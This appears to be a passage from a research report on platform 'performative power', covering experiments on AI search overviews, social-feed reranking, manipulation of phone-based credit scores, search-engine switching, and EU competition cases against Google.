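Over all searches, with or without an overview, people made 0.52 outgoing clicks per search in the control group and 0.64 when the extension removed overviews. If the data are outgoing clicks, Google's performative power is therefore at least 0.12 clicks per search for these participants. Most of them did not notice any change or were unsure, and both groups rated their searches about equally good. Websites, however, lose visitors when overviews are shown. Agarwal and Sen found that people who clicked stayed about as long with overviews as without, which does not support Google's argument that overviews send websites better visitors.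 Links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8% of clicks.

The AI Mode group made even fewer outgoing clicks, about 0.36 per search, but many of its members uninstalled the extension or bypassed it, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory. The dropout rate suggests that people who accept a small change without noticing may refuse a drastic one. These participants could easily refuse by returning to ordinary Google search, and the experiment doesn't show how many would have switched to a rival if they couldn't.

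### Effects on particular websites

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studied the same change without an experiment. It compared visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles. Overviews were not yet standard in most places where people read those versions. After May 2024, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French.

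These losses are much smaller than 38%, but they average over readers who mostly never saw an overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, and about 90% of searches worldwide are on Google. A loss of 38% per affected search would produce the measured declines if overviews appeared on 35% to 40% of the American Google searches that would otherwise have led to Wikipedia. That share is uncertain. In browsing data from US adults, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found overviews on about 18% of all searches, though they may be more common for the factual questions that Wikipedia answers. The comparison between languages also can't rule out other changes that affected English readers at the same time.

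AI overviews don't hurt every website. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compared sexually explicit Reddit communities, which Google excludes from its overviews, with communities the overviews can draw on. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, the study found that overviews increased the number of comments and commenters. They suggest this is because overviews cite Reddit unusually often, which gives it more visibility than its usual place among the results.

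The effect may also differ when the provider of the answer owns the sources. Before launching an AI search feature on its site, *The Washington Post* randomly showed some readers an AI answer above the usual search results, with links to up to five of its articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared 10,922 readers who got the AI answer with 26,639 who saw only the usual results, and concluded that the feature made readers' collective attention more diverse. A newspaper has an incentive to send readers to its own articles, while a search engine that answers a question itself keeps the reader on its page.

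### Reranking hostile posts on X

Much of the concern about social media is about its effect on attitudes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order of posts on X affects how people feel about supporters of the other party. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and had a language model score the political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They treated a post as harmful if it expressed at least four of these attitudes.

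The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. It had two parallel trials, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved harmful posts far down the feed, which reduced participants' exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted harmful posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants spent three days with their normal feed and then seven with the altered one.

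Afterwards, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer harmful posts were 2.11 points warmer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more were 2.48 points colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Both intervals barely exclude zero, so the true effects could be very small, but finding similar effects in opposite directions is more convincing than either result alone.

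Short surveys within the feed also found about 5 points less anger in the trial that reduced exposure and 5 points more in the one that increased it, on a 100-point scale. The effects on emotions did not show up in the survey after the experiment. The experiment had no measurable effect on how long people used X.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Ten days is too short to tell whether such effects last. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a six-month experiment with 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. It lasted from September 2024 to February 2025. Each participant got either the normal feeds or one of five new rankings, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

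One ranking moved up posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned. Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage. A third added posts that contradict stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted people in both parties would value. The last added news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings.

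Together, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues consider this similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party, while part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling cooler toward their own party.

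The evidence for an effect on hostility is fairly weak. Hostility was one of ten main outcomes, and the effect was significant only at the 5% level. If no ranking had any effect and the ten outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would be significant at that level. The main reason to take the result seriously is that it agrees with the experiment on X. The rankings had no significant effect on empathy, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes.

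### Performative power over attitudes

Neither experiment was designed to measure performative power, and using them to estimate it is this report's own interpretation. It treats a person's feelings toward a party as the data, the difference in points as the distance, and the tested rankings as actions available to the provider. Under this interpretation, the experiment on X gives a lower bound of about 2.5 points on X's power over its participants' feelings toward the other party, though the confidence interval includes bounds close to zero.

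The average effect of the five rankings, 0.027 standard deviations, is a safer lower bound on $P$ than the largest estimate, 0.044 for adding news. Since $P$ is a supremum, it is at least as large as the effect of the best ranking, which must be at least the average. The largest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too high, because it is often the largest partly by chance. This hardly matters for Powermeter, because its largest gap is much bigger than chance could plausibly explain.

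A social network could probably have a larger effect than these extensions. In the longer experiment, the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and it started from the 30 to 50 posts that the site had already selected. People who write posts also had no reason to change what they wrote, because almost all their readers still had the normal feed. Stray and colleagues expect that rewarding constructive posts across a whole site would lead creators to write more of them, which would increase the effect. That is plausible, but no experiment on individual users can test it.

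Individual users had time to react in other ways, because each person kept the same ranking for months. Unlike Powermeter, this experiment could therefore detect people gradually spending less time on a site. The new rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, and increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. The increase suggests that X's own ranking did not maximize time spent on the site, although sites are often assumed to aim for that. None of these changes resembles the departure of users that removes performative power in the model of two competing providers. However, the rankings were designed to be tolerable, and the sample excludes anyone who removed the extension within the first week.

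## Field evidence: do people adjust their features, and do they switch?

The theorem that two competing providers have no performative power assumes that people change their features when they benefit from doing so, and that they choose whichever provider requires less of them. Researchers have tested the first assumption with phone users in Kenya and the second with people who search the web on desktop computers in the United States.

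### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that compute a credit score from how applicants use their phones. Some borrowers game the scores. In one reported case, a man studied a lender's approvals for months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 from it in a day and disappeared.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, imitated these apps in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use and offered each participant a weekly "challenge". In control weeks, the payment did not depend on behavior. A simple challenge rewarded one behavior at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. A few imposed a penalty instead. A complex challenge promised up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from a participant's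 phone use that they were, for example, a high earner. Making extra calls to win this reward is feature manipulation, because the calls do not raise anyone's income.

Payments rose with every call or text instead of jumping at a threshold. The researchers assumed that changing a behavior by $d$ units costs $cd^2/2$, so each further unit costs more than the last. If each unit earns a reward of $r$, the best change is $r/c$. They estimated $c$ at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, with costs in cents. At one cent per text or call, the average person would send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls.

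A direct comparison of weeks with and without rewards gave a similar estimate of 24.5 more texts for each cent of reward, but with a standard error of 16. None of the five main behaviors shows a significant response by itself. The evidence that people responded comes from a joint test of the rewarded behaviors ($p < 0.001$). Behavior changed roughly in proportion to the reward, as the assumed costs imply, although people reacted less to penalties.

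Rewards also affected behaviors that earned nothing. Participants whose reward depended on missed incoming calls sent about four more texts for each cent of reward, perhaps to ask friends to call them. An investigator who recorded only the features in a provider's rule would miss such effects and could underestimate the provider's performative power.

Asking people how they would react is a poor substitute for paying them and observing what they do. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compare the experiment with answers to hypothetical questions. The answers implied that calls were only about 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, while the experiment implied that they were about 14 times as hard.

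Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) report in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the study, that they used focus groups to find the best ways to change each behavior and discussed such methods with participants at enrollment. The results may therefore be closer to what experienced borrowers would do than to how people would first react.

### What happened when participants learned the rule

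In the complex challenges, some participants learned only what the app would try to guess. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different behavior. For instance, under the standard rule for income, they earned about 0.6 shillings more for each call they made and 0.4 shillings less for each text they sent.

Participants who did not know this rule made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts than in control weeks, so on average they moved in the opposite direction from the one it rewarded. Those who knew it made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically significant. Across all the complex challenges, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when participants knew the rule, compared with 39% when they did not. But only 17% of the changes with the rule known, and 14% with it unknown,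 were both in that direction and statistically significant. Knowing the rule seems to help people change their behavior in the rewarded direction, but the evidence from behavior alone is weak.

The effect on the rules' accuracy is clearer. The table shows the typical gap between what participants earned and what they would have earned if the app had known the characteristic it was guessing:

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
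|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed to anticipate manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The other rule gave less weight to behaviors that are easy to change. For income, it cut the penalty per text sent by almost three quarters and ignored texts received. Disclosure raised its error by about 11%. Björkegren and colleagues report 9.3% because they compare its error when disclosed with the *standard* rule's error when secret. The estimates differ between drafts. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, gave 17% for the standard rule and 6% for the other.

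People can manipulate their features a lot even when the provider's accuracy falls only slightly. If everyone sent ten more texts, the provider could subtract ten from every count and predict as well as before, although everyone would have wasted some effort. Errors arise because some people manipulate more easily than others. The researchers estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of this ability finds manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

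The model nevertheless overestimated how much disclosure would hurt the standard rule. From the responses to simple challenges, the researchers had predicted an error of $7.78 after disclosure, far above the actual $4.64. For the other rule, they predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. A theory of strategic behavior can therefore help a provider choose a rule even when it overestimates the error of a standard one.

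Payments averaged only $3 to $4 a week, and manipulation can be extensive when more money is involved. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Colombian welfare program in which local officials learned the eligibility rule, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

### Paying people to try Bing

The Kenyan participants had only one provider available. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied what keeps people with a provider when a rival is available. They tracked US desktop users in spring 2024 with a browser extension that recorded which search engine each person used. The final sample contained 1,461 people, 96% of whom had been using Google.

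The researchers divided the Google users into four main groups. A control group received unrelated instructions about bookmarks. The active choice group had to choose a default search engine for their address bar and then got help setting it. A third group was offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks and then made the same active choice. The last group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change back.

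| Group | Bing's share of searches at first | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1% | 1% |
| Active choice | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Paid for two weeks, then active choice | 60% | 22% |
| Paid for two days, no reminder | 73% | 40% |

Many people were nearly indifferent between the two search engines. An offer of $1 gave Bing a 31% share for the two weeks. But some strongly preferred Google. Bing's share reached only 64% with an offer of $10 and 74% with $25.

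### Switching costs, beliefs and inattention

The groups differ in ways that let Allcott and colleagues separate three reasons for staying with Google.

Only 1.2% of the active choice group chose to switch to Bing when guided through changing the settings, which suggests that the effort of changing them was not what kept most people from using Bing. The researchers estimate the switching cost at less than half a cent per two weeks.

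Beliefs matter more. After two weeks, people who had switched to Bing for $10 were offered the same choice as the active choice group, and a third kept Bing. They may have liked Bing more to begin with, so it is fairer to compare the whole groups, including people who refused the money. On that basis, 22% of the group offered $10 chose Bing, against 2.5% of the active choice group. In an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, but 57% said they had got used to it, so some of the effect may be habit instead of a corrected belief.

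Inattention explains much of the remaining difference. Bing kept a 40% share in the group that got no reminder, compared with 22% in the group that had to choose again. When asked why they still used Bing, 42% of the people without a reminder said they had forgotten to change back or it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred it. In the researchers' model, 34% of users never reconsider their search engine (confidence interval 20% to 41%). Some people mentioned effort, so inattention and switching costs are less distinct than the separate estimates suggest.

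The experiment also tested whether people abandon a provider that serves them badly. For half of the Google users offered $10, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. Among those who accepted, this cut the click rate on the top result by 15 percentage points and lowered their ratings of Bing. It reduced Bing's market share by only 3.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true loss could be from nothing to about 9 points. These people were new to Bing and may have assumed its results were always this poor. Long-standing users might react more strongly to a sudden decline.

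### What would happen if the defaults changed?

The researchers used their model to simulate several policies for the US desktop market. Consumer surplus in the table is the dollar value that users get from their search engine, compared with the present situation:

| Policy or change | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Present situation | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
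| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

A choice screen has little effect because most people who have never used Bing choose Google. Allcott and colleagues note that Decarolis, Li and Paternollo also found small effects from the European Union's mandatory choice screen on Android phones. Requiring an active choice in every browser would raise Google's share slightly, to 89.1%, because some users of Microsoft's Edge, where Bing is the default, would switch to Google. This fits the theoretical argument in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) that defaults covering most users usually harm consumers when a dominant provider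 holds them, but a smaller provider's narrow defaults can encourage entry and investment. Abolishing all defaults may therefore be unwise.

Making Bing the default everywhere would change market shares the most, but it would leave many people with a search engine they like much less. The estimated loss of $73 is uncertain because it depends on people who strongly prefer Google but never switch back, and the experiment lasted only two months. The loss would be smaller if inattentive users eventually noticed the change. The estimate also assumes that nobody values Google over Bing by more than $25 per two weeks. Raising that cap to $50 increases the loss to about $110.

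Data sharing does little because extra data would improve Bing's results only slightly, and most Google users would never see the improvement. The researchers estimate from Bing's records of new search terms that access to Google's data would raise the click rate on Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their analysis speculative. The main simulations have been fairly stable across versions. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) estimated that Bing's share would be 26% without any of the frictions, and the later version puts it at 24%.

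All these figures come from paid survey takers on desktop computers. Switching may be harder on phones, and people who take surveys for money may respond more readily to a $10 offer than others would.

### What this means for free switching

In desktop search, people can switch providers with almost no effort, as the two-provider model assumes. But the model's conclusion also requires them to notice a better offer and judge it correctly, and many search users do neither.

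Even partial inattention would restore some performative power. In the earlier example, both providers accept people whose feature is at least 0.566, and neither has any power. Suppose a third of each provider's users never consider the rival. If one provider raises its threshold to 0.907, it loses its other users but earns about 2.3 units per 100 people in the population instead of breaking even. The old thresholds are therefore no longer an equilibrium, even though switching is free. The features of the provider's original users change by about 0.013 on average, a third of the 0.04 that a provider without rivals could cause.

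A third is probably too high for many services with thresholds. Someone who needs a loan has more reason to compare lenders than someone looking up a recipe has to compare search engines. But lenders rarely publish their rules, and the Kenyan participants who did not know a rule showed little sign of learning what it rewarded. Applicants who don't know the rules would also find it hard to tell which of two lenders demands less.

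Neither experiment measures manipulation before and after a rival enters. The search users did not have to change their features to be accepted, and the phone users had no second provider. A direct test could follow the same loan applicants before and after a second lender enters the market, recording their original features, what they spend on changing them and which lender they use. Even if the theory is right, the total amount of manipulation might not fall. In the earlier example with evenly spread applicants, competition changes who manipulates but not the total.

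## Competition law: the Google Shopping case and the measurement of power

Competition authorities usually judge a seller's power by its prices or market share, but neither measure works well for a search engine that people use for free. Hardt and colleagues proposed performative power partly to address this problem. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then designed their Powermeter experiment around Google Shopping, an EU case about whether Google had used its search page to divert visitors from its rivals.

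### Why prices and market shares work badly

The Lerner index is the part of a price that exceeds marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit:

$$\text{Lerner index} = \frac{\text{price} - \text{marginal cost}}{\text{price}}$$

A seller that charges \$10 for something that costs \$6 to supply has an index of $(10-6)/10 = 0.4$. Under perfect competition, the price falls to marginal cost, so the index is zero.

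The Lerner index, which is price minus marginal cost, divided by price, is undefined for Google search because users pay nothing. Advertisers do pay, but a high markup on ads does not show how far Google can change what people click on. The index is also hard to interpret for digital products that people pay for. A small newspaper that charges \$5 a month for a digital subscription and spends five cents supplying it has an index of 0.99, however many competitors it has.

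The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of all providers' market shares, with each share measured in percent. If three providers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is $2{,}500 + 900 + 400 = 3{,}800$. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with many tiny providers scores close to zero.

This index depends on where one draws the boundary of the market. Suppose that out of every 100 searches on general search engines, Google handles 90 and Bing 10, which gives an index of 8,200. Suppose people also make 100 product searches on Amazon. If a regulator counts those in the same market, the shares become 45%, 5% and 50%, and the index falls to 4,550, although nobody has changed their behavior. Either boundary is defensible, because Amazon competes with Google for someone who wants a kettle but not for someone with a medical question.

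Hardt and colleagues quote two reports from 2019 on this difficulty. The Stigler Committee, a group of academics who studied digital platforms, warned that the complexity of these markets "can make market definition another hurdle to effective enforcement". In a report for the European Commission, Jacques Crémer and coauthors called for "less emphasis on analysis of market definition" and more on how a provider's conduct does harm. Hardt and colleagues present performative power as a response to that call.

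### What Google did

Google's change to its search algorithm moved rival price comparison sites down the page, often by several places. Google also showed its own comparison service in an eye-catching box that rivals could not use. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominant position in several national search markets. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Google fined a record €2.4bn by European Commission*, many highly ranked rivals appeared only on page four of the results, and the Commission had evidence that clicks on certain rival sites fell by more than 90%.

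The Commission also had to define markets, and it treated comparison sites as separate from merchant platforms, where people can buy directly. In its fact sheet, reposted on the website Relayto, it added that the conduct would have been abusive even if both belonged to one market, because comparison sites would still be the closest competitors to Google's service. That boundary therefore mattered less than one might expect, though the case still depended on Google's dominance in general search.

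### The click evidence and Google's objections

To link the lost visitors to Google's conduct, the European Commission needed to show that people's clicks depend on where a result appears. It reported in its press release on the decision that the ten results on the first page get about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results. The top result alone gets about 35%, while the first result on page two gets about 1%. These figures do not separate the effect of position from that of relevance, since a search engine tries to put the most relevant results first. The Commission therefore also relied on a finding that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about 50%. TechCentral.ie reports that the Commission ran experiments on this question and analyzed the equivalent of 1.7 billion searches.

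In the Powermeter experiment, the same move reduced clicks on the first result by about 63%. The two estimates are fairly close, given that they come from different people and were made years apart.

Neither estimate measures the full effect of Google's conduct, because a drop of two places is much milder than a drop to page four. The fall of more than 90% in some rivals' clicks is consistent with the larger demotion, but clicks can also fall over time for other reasons, such as shoppers moving to Amazon. The Commission's 50% estimate also excludes the effect of the box. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues believe they were the first to publish figures on the combined effect of demoting a result and adding a box.

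Google challenged the decision in court, alleging methodological errors among other things. The EU's General Court largely upheld the decision, and Google appealed to the Court of Justice. According to the law firm Hammarskiöld (2024), Google argued on appeal that the General Court had misjudged the causal link between the conduct and its probable effects. It also argued that the Commission should have examined whether the conduct could drive out competitors as efficient as Google.

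An experiment like Powermeter can help with the first argument, because it shows whether a lower position reduces clicks. It cannot settle the second, because whether an efficient rival survives the loss also depends on its costs and on how else it can attract visitors.

On September 10, 2024, the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal and upheld the fine (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). According to Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping*, the Court held that favoring one's own service is not "as a general rule" a departure from fair competition, but that Google's conduct was discriminatory. Proving that a search engine can move a large share of clicks would therefore not be enough to win such a case.

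### How much of a rival's traffic can Google redirect?

Powermeter measured clicks on Google's page, while a competition case is about visits to a rival's website. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues connect the two in a thought experiment. Suppose 80% of a comparison site's visits come from Google, and 70% of those come while the site is one of the top two ordinary results. Algorithmic distortion, the share of its clicks that a result loses, is 0.66 in first place, and they assume that it is 20% smaller in second place. To be cautious, they apply the smaller figure to both places:

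$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times (0.8 \times 0.66) \approx 0.30$$

Out of every 100 visits to the site, 80 come from Google, and 56 of those come while the site is in the top two results. Google can redirect 53% of those 56 visits, or about 30, away from the site.

Only one of the four inputs comes from the experiment:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits that come from Google | 80% | Assumed, but close to a figure of up to 82% in the Google Shopping decision |
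| Share of those visits while in the top two | 70% | Assumed |
| Distortion in first place | 0.66 | Measured, on searches with a shopping box |
| Distortion in second place, relative to first | 0.8 | Assumed |

(Mendler-Dünner and colleagues date the 82% to 2022 but credit it to the 2017 decision, so one of the two must be wrong.)

Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, halving any of them halves the result. Here is what happens if we change one at a time:

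| Change | Traffic that Google can redirect |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 40% of visits come from Google | 15% |
| 35% of the visits from Google come while in the top two | 15% |
| Distortion is as high in second place as in first | 37% |
| Distortion in first place is 0.53 (shopping box and demotion, without other ads) | 24% |
| Distortion in first place is 0.44 (demotion only) | 20% |

The assumption about second place is reasonable, since Powermeter found losses of 44% and 39% when the first and second results each moved down one place. The 70% figure matters much more, but it isn't based on any data. An authority could replace it with a real figure by asking Google for its records.

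For the Google Shopping case, 24% is a better estimate than 30%. The distortion of 0.66 includes the effect of ordinary ads at the top of the page, but the case was about the box and the demotion.

Even 24% could be too low, because the calculation moves the site down by only one place and assumes it loses nothing when it ranks third or lower. But it could also be too high, because some people who no longer see a link to the site will type in its address, and those who search for it by name will probably scroll down. The distortion is an average over all kinds of first results on a small number of searches, so it may not apply to comparison sites.

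The timing of the data also matters. After losing 30 of its 100 visits, the site has 70 left, of which 50 come from Google. An investigator who measured Google's share at that point would get about 71% instead of 80% and underestimate the site's loss.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's later Digital Markets Act also avoids the need to define a market. Under the Act, the Commission names certain large providers as gatekeepers, which must then follow a list of rules. One rule forbids them to rank their own services above similar services from others. The Commission does not have to prove dominance in each case.

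*Case DMA.100193* (2026) sets out how the European Commission applied this rule to Google. The Commission named Google's parent company, Alphabet, a gatekeeper in September 2023, and the rule took effect for Google Search on March 7, 2024. The Commission opened proceedings less than three weeks later, and on July 23, 2026, it found that Google had broken the rule.

The EU fined Google €460 million for search bias and another €430 million for restrictions on app developers in Google Play, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). Google had 60 days to comply, after which it risked penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

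The decision covers nine Google services, including product listings, flights, hotels, sports results and a solitaire game. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission had to establish for each that Google offers a service distinct from search itself, that others offer similar services that also appear in the results, and that Google treats its own more favorably. A flight search, for instance, becomes a distinct service once people can filter and compare offers on the results page. None of these conditions requires measuring how many clicks the favorable treatment shifts.

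On September 8, 2026, Google introduced a new results page in Europe. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a layout with one specialized search engine at the top, followed by two more with fewer details, and then a carousel of hotels, airlines and restaurants without features such as real-time prices. Mehta (2026) reports in *Google Search is being forced to change* that rivals such as Expedia and Booking.com can now appear before Google's own services, but Google's algorithm still decides the order. A Google official called the change the biggest drop in quality in the search engine's history. Stanciuc points out that all the figures behind this claim come from Google.

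The Commission does not appear to have ruled publicly on the new page by early December 2026. Google went to court in September over separate orders about search data and Android, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Rivals are preparing to claim damages, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026).

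### What performative power could add

No authority or court appears to have used the concept of performative power so far. The closest connection is Gabriele Carovano, one of the researchers behind Powermeter, who works at the Italian competition authority. The paper notes that his opinions are not necessarily the authority's.

The measure seems most useful for judging remedies. Suppose Google demotes the comparison site by one place and adds a shopping box. With the other inputs unchanged, the site loses 24% of its traffic. Removing only the box still leaves a loss of about 20%, while restoring only the site's position reduces the loss to about 10%. These figures are rough, partly because the estimate for demotion alone comes from all kinds of searches, but they suggest that an authority should care more about the ranking than the box.

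An authority could test Google's new European page in a similar way. A browser extension could randomly swap the specialized search engine at the top with the carousel below it, then record where people click and how satisfied they are. This would provide independent evidence on Google's warning about quality. It would also help with a recurring dispute. Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* reports that Google told a tribunal it had ended the practices behind the 2017 fine, while others maintain that rivals are still at a disadvantage.

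Damages claims also require an estimate of lost visits, and a claimant could replace the assumed inputs with its own records. But the claimant would need to estimate the effect of what Google actually did, which may be smaller than Google's performative power, the largest effect it could have had.

Performative power seems less useful for establishing that a provider has broken the law. In an abuse-of-dominance case, the authority must still show that the provider is dominant in some market. Performative power can be measured without defining a market, so it can supplement that analysis but not replace it. Once the Commission has designated a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, it needs neither a market definition nor a measurement of power.

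A high value of performative power also does not show harm, because a search engine moves clicks whether it demotes fraudulent shops or honest rivals. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave investigators to judge whether a figure like 30% threatens competition.

The two sides would probably also disagree about which actions belong in the action set. Google can redirect up to 80% of the comparison site's traffic if the set includes removing the site from Google altogether, but 20% if it includes only demotion by one place. Google could object that it would never demote a useful result, since people might leave for another search engine. An authority could most easily defend including actions that the provider has already taken, such as the demotions in the Google Shopping case. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that the measure's place in existing law is an open question.

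Measurements could still help authorities decide what to investigate next. Rijo notes that the July decision makes no finding on AI Overviews, which reduced clicks to other websites in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.
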